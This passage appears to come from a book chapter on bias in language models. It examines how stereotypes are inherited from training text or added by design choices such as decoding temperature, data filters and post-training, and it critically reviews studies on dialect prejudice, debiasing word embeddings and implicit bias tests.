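Anna loses the job whether the contractor's software got its preference for men from old text or from a choice its developer made, but a developer correcting the software needs to know which, because the repairs differ. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves after retraining. The other uses people's ratings of job applicants to build a model that predicts who will be suitable, and finds that it rates women lower. He adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes, because the new ratings carry the same prejudice.

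### Seven sources of harm

The heart-attack model had representation bias and the hiring model had measurement bias, two of the seven sources of harm that Suresh and Guttag distinguish.

| Source of harm | Where it lies | How it arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical bias | The world | Accurate data record an unjust state of affairs | Text that links nurses with women |
| Representation bias | The data | Some groups are missing or rare | A picture collection with few photographs from India |
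| Measurement bias | The data | A stand-in measures something badly, or differently for different groups | Arrests used as a measure of crime |
| Aggregation bias | The model | One model treats all groups alike, although the same words mean different things among them | A general tool that takes a local rapper's lyrics in Chicago teenagers' tweets for aggression |
| Learning bias | The model | The training objective or another modelling choice widens gaps in performance | Privacy protection that weakens the influence of rare examples |
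| Evaluation bias | Testing | The test data don't resemble the people the model will be used on | Face collections with 4.4 or 7.4 percent dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | Use | People use a system for something it was not built to do | Predictions of reoffending used to set the length of a sentence |

A language model can inherit historical bias and representation bias from its corpus. Measurement bias matters less in pretraining, where nobody labels the text, but it can enter when developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers. Evaluation bias doesn't directly change a model, but a poor test can hide a fault and lead developers to prefer models that have it.

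The list helps a developer think of possible causes, but finding the cause in a particular model takes a comparison or an experiment.

### Three tests

| Test | If there is no difference | If there is a difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the model's rate with the corpus rate | The model may have inherited the pattern | Something other than the proportions in the corpus strengthened or weakened it |
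| Hold the design fixed and change the text | The bias doesn't depend on the text that changed | The text contributes to the bias |
| Hold the text fixed and change the design | The bias doesn't depend on that design choice | The design choice contributes to the bias |

In the experiments described earlier, Biderman and colleagues changed only the pronouns in Pythia's training text. Lauscher and Glavaš kept the text the same and changed the embedding method. That change alone removed the association between African American names and unpleasant words.

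A bias can depend on both the text and the design, so evidence that one contributes doesn't rule out the other. If researchers remove every novel from a corpus and the bias remains, the text may still be the source, because the newspapers may contain the same pattern. A model's rates should be compared with counts from its training text rather than with labour statistics, because the model learns about the workforce only from text.

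Both experiments also need to measure how much models vary by chance. Two models with the same training text and design will still differ if they start from different random numbers or process the text in a different order. A difference between models trained on two corpora means little unless we know how large this chance variation is.

### Following bias through training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured all of this on an unusually large scale, using more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Most came from Pythia and from OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also compared 10 versions of one Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. A further comparison covered 25 models that differed in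 their recipe for pretraining data.

The test sentences came from a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,677 sentence pairs, and from StereoSet, which has 2,106. In a typical pair, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other describes it as full of diligent people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A model that favors neither kind of sentence should in theory score 50.

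In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, the CrowS-Pairs score rose most steeply within the first 6.82 percent of pretraining. In a separate run from the same starting point, with more frequent checkpoints, the score was 46.1 percent before training, 55.9 percent after 10,000 steps and 57.7 percent after 20,000, which is about 1 percent of the full pretraining. The model also got better at predicting the last word of a passage over the same period. After that, the overall CrowS-Pairs score changed little.

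The scores from before training also show a weakness in the measure. An untrained model contains no information about any group, but this one scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 57 percent of the pairs about gender and only 21 percent of those about religion. The scoring method must favour some sentences for reasons unrelated to prejudice, such as how the tokeniser splits their words. The change in a score during training is therefore more informative than its distance from 50 percent. After 20,000 steps, the religion score rose to 41 percent. Anyone who took 50 as neutral would conclude that the model was biased against religious stereotypes, although training had moved it a long way towards them.

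To connect the scores with the text, Yahia and colleagues calculated PMI from samples of each model's own corpus. For the Italian example, they would subtract the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy", counting words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. They then tested whether a larger difference in the corpus went with a stronger preference in the model, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such relation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the relation was positive and statistically significant for both OLMo 2 and Pythia on both collections of sentences, and stayed fairly stable through later training.

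The link between particular preferences and particular word counts is good evidence of inherited bias, but it is only a correlation. A third factor, such as how natural a sentence sounds, could affect both the counts and the model's probabilities. Biderman and colleagues' experiment with pronouns provides causal evidence for gender, but not for nationality or religion.

### What chance and the data recipe change

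The 10 Pythia models each had 410 million parameters and were trained on the same text. Their total scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 percent on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6 to 59.5 percent on StereoSet. Scores in some categories varied much more, with those for stereotypes about physical appearance ranging from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Yahia and colleagues conclude that a stable total can hide large differences in individual categories.

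The physical appearance category has only 72 pairs, however, so the whole gap amounts to 14 of them. If each model had chosen at random, with a 57 percent chance of favouring the stereotype in each pair (the average for this category), the scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The actual figure was 5.9. On the 320 gender pairs, the models varied less than half as much as they would have by chance. The seeds therefore seem to have produced much the same preferences about gender, but the physical appearance category is too small to show whether they did so there.

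The 25 models with different data recipes had 1 billion parameters each and trained on 100 billion tokens. Some recipes used different web collections, some left out a source such as Reddit, and others kept only the documents that a quality filter rated highest. Total scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 percent on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4 to 63.7 percent on StereoSet. The table shows the effect of two filters, one from the developers of the DCLM corpus and one that selects educational text.

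| Original corpus | Documents kept | CrowS-Pairs score | StereoSet score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon+CC | Top 10% by the DCLM filter | 56.1% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 10% by the DCLM filter | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 3% by the educational filter | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

Yahia and colleagues infer that the effect of filtering depends on the corpus, because the DCLM filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one corpus and lowered it for the other. The evidence for this is weak. On StereoSet, the score rose for both corpora. The CrowS-Pairs changes of 3.7 and 1.9 points are also smaller than the 3.9-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring Pythia seeds, and each recipe was tested with only one seed. The 7.2-point fall with the educational filter is harder to attribute to chance, since the margins of error before and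 after filtering don't overlap.

Leaving out Reddit moved gender scores closer to 50 on both collections, but it moved race scores in opposite directions. Mixing corpora didn't produce a steady trend. A blend with 75 percent DCLM-Baseline scored higher on StereoSet than either corpus in it.

Training text can matter even though these differences are small. All 25 recipes consist mainly of English text, much of it from the web, and the different samples describe the same societies. If they share the same patterns, a model will inherit similar preferences from each. Unlike replacing one web collection with another, swapping the pronouns altered the pattern itself, so it changed Pythia's preferences far more.

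### Looking inside the models

Yahia and colleagues also examined whether post-training changes how a model represents a stereotype. They compared small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model normally on both sentences of a pair and record its internal vectors. The difference between the sentences' log-probabilities is its preference.
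2. Add random noise to the embedding of the group word, such as "Italy". This disrupts the cue and changes the preference.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded vectors. If the preference returns, that vector carries information on which it depends.

The measure of recovery is:

recovery = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (normal preference − noisy preference)

A value of 1 means one vector restores the whole preference, and 0 means it restores none. The same positions and layers mattered before and after post-training. The researchers then inserted vectors from the model before post-training into the post-trained model, and vice versa. The transplanted vectors restored about as much of the preference as each model's own vectors.

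The preferences changed modestly in strength. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1 percent stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7 percent stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9 percent weaker in Llama 3.2. Racial stereotypes became slightly weaker in all three. Post-training also barely altered the models' weights. On a scale where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction, the typical similarity was 0.995 for OLMo 2, 0.9999 for Qwen2.5 and 0.987 for Llama 3.2. Very different internal representations would have been surprising in such similar models.

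The experiment measures the probability a model assigns to prewritten sentences, not what it writes when a user asks a question. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a question-answering test, but the two smaller OLMo 2 models kept choosing the same answer letter. Since the stereotyped answers were spread evenly over the letters, a model that did this could get a bias score near zero even if it showed clear preferences on the other tests. A developer who relied on BBQ alone might have declared these models fair, which is an example of evaluation bias.

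Ordinary post-training left these preferences largely in place in small models, and the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. Most of the changes to the pretraining data didn't remove the preferences either. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that effective correction has to happen during pretraining.

### When a model exaggerates its data

The best-known early example of amplification comes from software that describes pictures. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied a system trained on pictures in which 67 percent of the people cooking were women. The system described the cook as a woman 84 percent of the time. It had inherited the association between women and cooking from the pictures and strengthened it.

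Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made a similar comparison for a language model. They used the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model because its training corpus, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents that mentioned it and counted the sentences in which it appeared with words for men or women. They then gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and collected 50 continuations for each prompt and setting. Including the output of two post-trained versions of the model, they collected more than 3 million texts.

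Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with words for women than with words for men in the Dolma sample. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent. For most occupations, women's share was lower in the text than in the American workforce, and slightly lower again in the pretrained model's continuations. Reporting bias and the choice of sources could explain the first drop, but not the second.

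Thaler and colleagues call the second loss amplification, which is only partly right. They measure the average difference between women's share in the model's texts and their share in the corpus. If women's share falls by the same amount in every occupation, the portrayal of engineers becomes more stereotyped, but that of homemakers becomes less so. A general tendency to write "he" would produce the same average as an exaggeration of each occupation's stereotype, and the two would need different remedies.

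The comparison also uses different units. In the corpus, the researchers counted any sentence that contained the occupation and a gendered word, even if "he" referred to a female nurse's patient. For the model, they counted whole texts and discarded any that mentioned both genders. These rules could produce a small gap between the two rates. The strong correlation between the rates across occupations is more convincing, because a counting rule that affected all occupations alike could not create it.

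Cross-entropy penalises exaggeration, so amplification must have another source. One possible source is limited capacity, which probably explains the exaggerated gender associations that Ethayarajh and colleagues found in word embeddings. Another is the rule that turns the model's probabilities into text, which is separate from the trained model.

### How the output is picked

Suppose a corpus continues a sentence about a surgeon with "he" 70 percent of the time and "she" 30 percent, and a model has learned these probabilities exactly. The developer still has to decide how the program picks a word. Plain sampling draws each word as often as its probability says. Many systems adjust the probabilities first with a setting called temperature:

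new probability of a word = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the words)

Here p is the model's probability for the word and T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one favours words that are already likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives about 84 and 16 percent.

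| Way of picking the word | "He" | "She" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the output contains no women surgeons, even though the model's probabilities match the corpus perfectly. A single story about a male surgeon is unremarkable, so detecting the omission requires collecting many answers to the same request or reading the probabilities directly.

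Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and drops the rest. With a total of 90 percent, a ratio of 70:30 stays the same because both words are needed to reach the total. But a ratio of 95:5 becomes 100:0, so people who were already rare disappear from the output.

Developers choose these settings because plain sampling occasionally draws a very unlikely word that spoils a text, and because lower temperatures make answers more consistent. Temperature is the easiest design choice to test, since changing it requires no new training.

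Thaler and colleagues ran that test, comparing plain sampling with three alternatives: a temperature of 0.7, top-p sampling at 90 percent, and sampling from only the 40 most likely words. In the model that had only been pretrained, the choice of method made little difference to the share of women. This seems to contradict the table, which gives a predicted shift of 7 points at a temperature of 0.7.

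One possible explanation is that an overall ratio of 70:30 can be an average over very different contexts. By the time a model writes a pronoun, it may have written a name or a description that makes one pronoun far more likely. Suppose 72 percent of contexts favor "he" by 95:5, and the other 28 percent favor "she" by the same ratio. Plain sampling gives about 70 percent "he" overall. Always picking the most likely word raises this only to 72 percent, because the context already settles nearly every choice. The worked example with the surgeon applies to text that leaves the choice open, such as a single-sentence answer or a translation from a language without gendered pronouns.

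Output settings can also hide a change made elsewhere. If another design choice had reduced the model's ratio from 70:30 to 60:40, a temperature of 0.5 would bring the output back to 69:31. A developer who compared only the output with the corpus would find a near match and wrongly conclude that the design had changed nothing.

### What filters remove

Before pretraining, developers filter out most of the text they collect from the web, because much of it is spam, duplicated text or abuse. The filtering rules can also remove ordinary writing by minorities.

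C4's list of forbidden words is the clearest example of bias added by design. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that the list removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English, a variety that many but not all Black Americans speak. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025), which calls the variety African American Language, repeated the comparison in a study of 12 mainly English corpora. A classifier based on Twitter posts identified 447,032 documents in the variety before the list was applied and 280,604 afterwards. The list removed 37 percent of these documents, compared with about 8 percent of all documents.

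The variety was rare in every corpus. The table gives the share of documents that the classifier assigned to it in five of them.

| Corpus | Share of documents in African American Language |
| --- | --- |
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (filtered for educational value) | 0.0009% |

Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample of the C4 documents. They found features of the variety in 44.7 percent of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60 percent, but in only 23 percent of those it rated above 90 percent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

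Much of the text that looked genuine poorly reflected how people speak. The readers judged that 51 percent of the texts with features of the variety in the filtered corpus were probably not written by native speakers. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the variety. About 12 percent of the documents overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on such text could learn a caricature of the variety, which is also scarce in the data.

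The word list removed many texts that the readers thought unsuitable for a model to generate, but it missed many others because writers disguise forbidden words with asterisks or unusual spellings. Filtering also changed which features of the variety remained. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less common afterward.

Newer corpora often rely on trained quality filters instead of word lists. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) built a filter like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 and applied it to American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The filter had learned a style of writing from its examples, and that style acted as a proxy for wealth, although no developer had designed the filter to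 favor rich schools.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to discard text classified as African American than text classified as white. This result is weaker than it looks because the test used documents with a classifier score of at least 80 percent, and human readers found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of such documents in C4. The filters may have been rejecting lists of search terms, which they are meant to remove.

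In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues tested the filters on genuine recorded conversations, tweets and song lyrics, and most filters rated the conversations highest. But such transcripts are scarce on the web, and the researchers suspect that the choice of sources affects African American English's share of a corpus more than filtering does. They did not train a language model, so they did not measure how much source choice or filtering changes a model's treatment of Black users.

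A filter can improve one measure of bias and worsen another. In the experiment by Yahia and colleagues, selecting the most educational 3 percent of DCLM-Baseline produced the lowest CrowS-Pairs score of all 25 recipes. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus also filtered for educational content, contains almost no African American Language. A developer who tested only for stereotypes would consider the filter a success and might never notice that it had removed text written in African American Language.

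Filtering also complicates the comparison of rates. If a model's output matches the filtered corpus, the bias looks inherited, but the developer's filter may have introduced it. An investigator has to compare the output with both the filtered corpus and the unfiltered text.

### Compression and privacy

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it takes less computing power to run. One method, pruning, deletes the weights that seem to matter least. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2020 experiment by Sara Hooker and colleagues in which pruning a classifier hurt its performance most on examples with rare attributes. A smaller model can store less information, and pruning tends to preserve the information used for common cases. Average accuracy may hardly fall, so developers can easily miss the loss.

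Some privacy protections have a similar effect. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can influence a model, which makes it harder to extract personal details from the model but also weakens the influence of groups with few examples. In a 2019 experiment that Suresh and Guttag describe, models trained with differential privacy did worse on underrepresented data than models trained without it.

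In both cases the text stays the same and the design changes, so the extra errors come from the design. But they fall on groups that were already rare in the data, and with balanced data the design would have had a smaller disparity to magnify. These experiments concern uneven performance in classifiers, so they are not evidence that compression strengthens a language model's stereotypes.

### Where inheritance ends and design begins

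Researchers have long argued over how much to blame data for the faults of machine-learning systems. Suresh and Guttag recall the heated debate that followed when a prominent researcher blamed biased data. They object that those who give this explanation treat data as a finished object and ignore the people who decided what to collect and how.

Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* that data can't be the whole explanation for bias, because two models trained on the same data can differ in how they treat a minority if their developers chose different objectives or compression methods. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises another of her arguments, that correcting the data requires a developer to know in advance which attributes will cause harm and to have complete, reliable labels for them. Developers rarely have that knowledge or those labels, and even when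 they have both, a model may use a proxy for the attribute.

The experiments with altered text partly answer this. Swapping pronouns in Pythia's training data worked, but a simple program can find and replace pronouns throughout a corpus. No such program exists for social class, and the dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues used was wrong more often than right in the documents they checked. Correcting the data is therefore most practical where Hooker's conditions hold. Where they don't, a developer may do better to change the design, even if the bias came from the text.

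*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) argues that inheriting harmful bias is part of the design. A language model's purpose is to approximate the distribution of human text. To do that well, it has to capture much of the thinking behind the text, including people's prejudices. Resnik gives three statements that are true of nurses in America today: a nurse works in healthcare, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion.

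The first statement is part of what "nurse" means. The other two happen to be true, and acting on the last can be wrong, for instance by assuming that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse. Resnik argues that a model trained only on the distribution of words has no basis for telling these statements apart. He adds that later training can't fully fix this, because developers deliberately keep the model close to its pretrained state to preserve its abilities.

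Resnik also proposes a measure of harmful bias based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the model's output distribution when it uses everything it knows about a case with its output distribution when information it ought not to use, such as a person's sex, has been removed. However, the preprint defines harmful bias as the inverse of this divergence. Software that ignored sex completely would have a divergence of zero and therefore infinite harmful bias, the opposite of what Resnik intends. Without the inverse, the measure works, and it resembles giving a hiring program matched applications from men and women.

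The strongest reply to Resnik is that people also write about norms. A web corpus contains many complaints about men who mistake a woman doctor for a nurse. A model has to predict those complaints too, and could learn from them which inferences people object to. Resnik accepts that a model can describe this distinction, but says this need not affect the associations it uses elsewhere. He acknowledges that he hasn't proved that models fail to encode the distinction. The safer version of his claim is that pretraining doesn't reward a model for acting on it, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on which word comes next.

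Resnik's conclusion also assumes that the model is trained on a huge and largely unselected sample of human writing. He concedes that a model trained on chosen materials might be less biased. So by his account, the objective makes a model copy harmful patterns only if the training text contains them. To fix this, he suggests a model that represents a word's stable meaning separately from what usually accompanies it. Such a model would settle Daumé's old disagreement with Bryson about whether gender is part of what "nurse" means in Daumé's favour, but Resnik doesn't offer a tested design.

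Another difficulty is that every corpus reflects developers' choices, such as using the web, starting from pages linked on Reddit or adding nineteenth-century newspapers. *Five views on the foundations of data science* presents a related argument by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who holds that none of these choices is neutral and that simply modelling the patterns in the data reflects values just as much as trying to remove them does.

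This argument is persuasive about responsibility. A company that trains a hiring model on text it knows to be skewed can't excuse the result by pointing to history. But the three tests are still useful, because a developer has to know whether replacing the text, the filter or the temperature would reduce the bias. The word "inherited" is useful too, as long as it refers to a named corpus and isn't taken to settle who is responsible for choosing that corpus.

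A bias can't always be divided into an inherited part and an added part. Suppose the developer edits the training passages about surgeons so that the ratio of "he" to "she" changes from 70:30 to 40:60. If the model picks words at random in proportion to their probability, the share of "he" in its output falls by 30 points. If it always picks the most likely word, the same edit reduces that share from 100 percent to zero. The effect of the text depends on the design, so there is no single correct figure for how much each contributed.

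Running all three tests requires the training corpus, the unfiltered text, and enough computing power to retrain the model. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind GPT-4o and Llama 3 because the companies have not released them. Outsiders can sometimes change a commercial model's temperature and count the pronouns in its answers, but they can't compare those answers with the training text or find out what the filters removed.

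## Does later training remove what was inherited?

Developers who find a prejudice in a finished model usually correct that model rather than retrain from scratch on different text. The first well-known attempt at such a correction dates from when word embeddings were the standard tool.

### Removing gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took their title from an analogy that word2vec embeddings of Google News articles had completed with "homemaker". Their correction had three steps:

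1. Subtract the vectors in ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and find the single direction that best accounts for the differences. This is the gender direction, g.
2. Take every word w that ought to be neutral and remove the part of its vector that lies along g, leaving w − (w · g)g. Then rescale the result to length 1.
3. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally close to both.

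Someone has to decide which words should be neutral. The researchers picked out 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. In effect they sided with Daumé against Bryson, because they removed the gender association from "nurse" but left it in "queen".

The correction worked by its developers' own measures. Most of a panel of ten people judged 19 percent of the original embedding's top 150 "she" and "he" analogies to be stereotyped, compared with 6 percent after the correction. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the corrected one gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

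Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked how much gender bias remained after the correction. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used a program, given no information about gender, to sort the corrected vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gender-leaning words. It correctly predicted the leanings of 88.9 percent of 4,000 others, down from 98.3 percent before the correction; guessing would give 50 percent.

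The vectors had 300 numbers each, and the correction removed a single direction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so anyone could infer the old association from those neighbors. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about this indirect bias and reported that some examples of it had improved, but they did not measure how much remained. A second method, which changed the training of GloVe so that gender would collect in one number that users could drop, left even more bias. The classifier was right 96.5 percent of the time on those vectors.

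The correction improved the one measurement of gender it targeted. But Gonen and Goldberg worried most about software such as a résumé classifier, which could learn to favour men from words that merely tend to go with men.

### Judging people by their dialect

During post-training, raters and developers penalise answers they recognise as prejudiced, so a prejudice that nobody recognises may survive. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this with African American English in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

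They borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In place of recordings they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and its translation "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and read off the probability of various adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. The association of an adjective x with the dialect is then:

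association(x) = average over all pairs of log [ P(x after the African American English text) / P(x after the standard text) ]

A positive value means the adjective is more probable after the dialect. Because people who use different dialects also tend to write about different things, the researchers ran a second version with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, and the results were much the same. They tested 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of Google's T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

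The adjectives came from a series of psychological studies that began at Princeton in 1933. Students chose from a list the five adjectives they thought best described each of several ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 1951, 1969 and 2012, and the answers about African Americans became steadily more favourable.

The models' associations with the dialect matched the students' answers from 1933 most closely. Agreement fell with each later study and was close to chance for 2012. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect, and also among the students' top five in the two earliest studies. These are covert stereotypes, which appear when a prompt contains a proxy for the group but doesn't name it. When the researchers named the group by writing "Black" in the prompt, the resulting overt stereotypes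 were much more positive and most resembled the answers from 2012. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top five overt adjectives were all positive and the top five covert ones were all negative.

The striking match with 1933 doesn't mean that the models learned the stereotypes from text of the 1930s. The 1933 answers were the most negative in the series, so a model with very negative associations would tend to match them best, whatever the source of those associations. Hofmann and colleagues point to modern web text, including parodies of the dialect. They also claim that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any ever recorded in people, but this compares answers to two different questions, since the students judged a named group and the models judged the writers of tweets.

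### Jobs and verdicts

The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. Overall, the models linked occupations less strongly with the dialect than with standard English. The links to the dialect were weakest for jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The jobs most strongly linked with it included cook, soldier and guard, along with several in music and entertainment. The strength of the link accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in the jobs' prestige, which Americans had rated in a 2012 survey.

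Two further experiments were imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death instead of life for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The conviction gap appeared in every model the test could be run on. The gap in death sentences appeared in all but T5, where one of the smaller versions caused the exception. The percentages isolate the effect of dialect, because nothing else about the defendant changed in the paired version. They don't forecast what a real legal tool would do, because the tweets had nothing to do with crime and no court would decide a case this way.

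Hofmann and colleagues also ran the tests on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on noisy text. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could explain the results. They then tested eight features of African American English one at a time, including "finna" for something about to happen and the omission of "is" or "are". Each feature alone triggered the stereotypes, and the effect was stronger in texts with more of these features.

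Larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect and had weaker overt stereotypes than small models, but their covert stereotypes were stronger.

### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of post-training by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human ratings, with GPT-3.5, which had been trained with them. They scored each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable).

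| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overt stereotypes | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Distance between them | 1.37 | 2.08 |

The overt stereotypes improved a great deal, while the change in the covert ones was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between the two grew because the answers about "Black" people got better. Human feedback did not make the covert stereotypes measurably worse, although some summaries of the study give that impression.

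The researchers argue that most people can recognise overt racism, so developers filter it out and raters mark it down, but that the example answers and ratings in common use contain nothing that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had also trained the GPT-3.5 series on a good deal of computer code, and each average comes from only nine prompts.

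The newest of the 12 models, a version of GPT-4, dates from June 2023, and companies have changed their post-training many times since. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the full set of tests on the largest current models, so the study is best read as strong evidence about the models of its time.

### Models that pass the usual tests

Dialect is only one way around a model's training to avoid prejudice. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with GPT-4's strong results on existing bias tests. On BBQ questions that didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time.

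Their own test resembles the association test psychologists use on people. The model is given a list of words and two labels, such as the names Julia and Ben, and asked to write one label after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype, plus the share of Ben's that do, minus 1. If Julia gets only words about weddings and Ben only words about offices, the score is 1. A random split gives about 0.

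Averaged across eight post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, scores showed stereotyping on 19 of 21 subjects. In one example, GPT-4 was given the labels "white" and "black" and put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. That example probably overstates the racial prejudice, because English has long used white for good and black for bad. Scores were lower, though still above zero, when the labels were African and Arab names.

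The researchers also had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and one for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. The models declined to answer in only about 20 percent of such decision tests.

Each of these decisions forces a choice between two people, which helps explain how a model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to inviting one applicant for interview and 0.88 to inviting an equally good one. If it assesses them separately and always picks the likelier answer, it invites both and an auditor sees no difference, but if it has to rank them, it always puts the first applicant ahead.

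### Two dialects side by side

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, applied this idea to the tweets Hofmann and colleagues had used. They asked three post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated the tweets one at a time in one condition, and saw both versions of a tweet together and rated both in the other.

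The researchers measured the gap for each trait by dividing the average difference between the two versions by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When the models rated tweets separately, all three favoured standard English, but most effects were small or moderate. The effect for articulation was among the largest, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, while determination showed almost no gap. When the models rated tweets side by side, the gaps widened for most traits. In DeepSeek-V3, the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 rose from eight to eleven, and the average effect grew by 52 percent.

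Some of these differences may have causes other than prejudice. A model asked to score two wordings of the same message may take the request as a hint that they differ. Ratings for articulation and sophistication may also partly measure how formal the writing is. Lower scores for intelligence are harder to explain this way, because both versions make the same point.

Kondapally and colleagues then told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In the side-by-side condition, these labels widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. When the models rated tweets separately, the labels had no consistent effect, and the gaps for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were somewhat smaller.

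The paper presents this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found overt stereotypes to be milder than covert ones. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race, "Black" or "White", and showed the model no dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues kept the dialect and also named it. A model could well have learned to speak favourably of Black people and still rate a tweet lower when told that it isn't in standard English.

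### A remedy that works about half the time

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to train the difference away in Llama. They recorded the score the model gave to the standard version of each tweet on its own, then fine-tuned the model to give both versions that score. They chose the standard version's scores as the target because these were less negative, and they acknowledge that this treats one dialect as the reference for the other.

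When the fine-tuned model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. The paper's lists of which traits improved are inconsistent, so it is safer to rely on the overall proportion. When the model compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits, including rudeness and aggression, and grew for the other eight, including intelligence and politeness. The training examples came from separate ratings, and what the model learned from them did not carry over reliably to comparisons, where the gaps had been largest.

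Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better than the fine-tuning. But the effect varied with the instruction's wording and from run to run, so a company could not rely on it.

### Stating an identity

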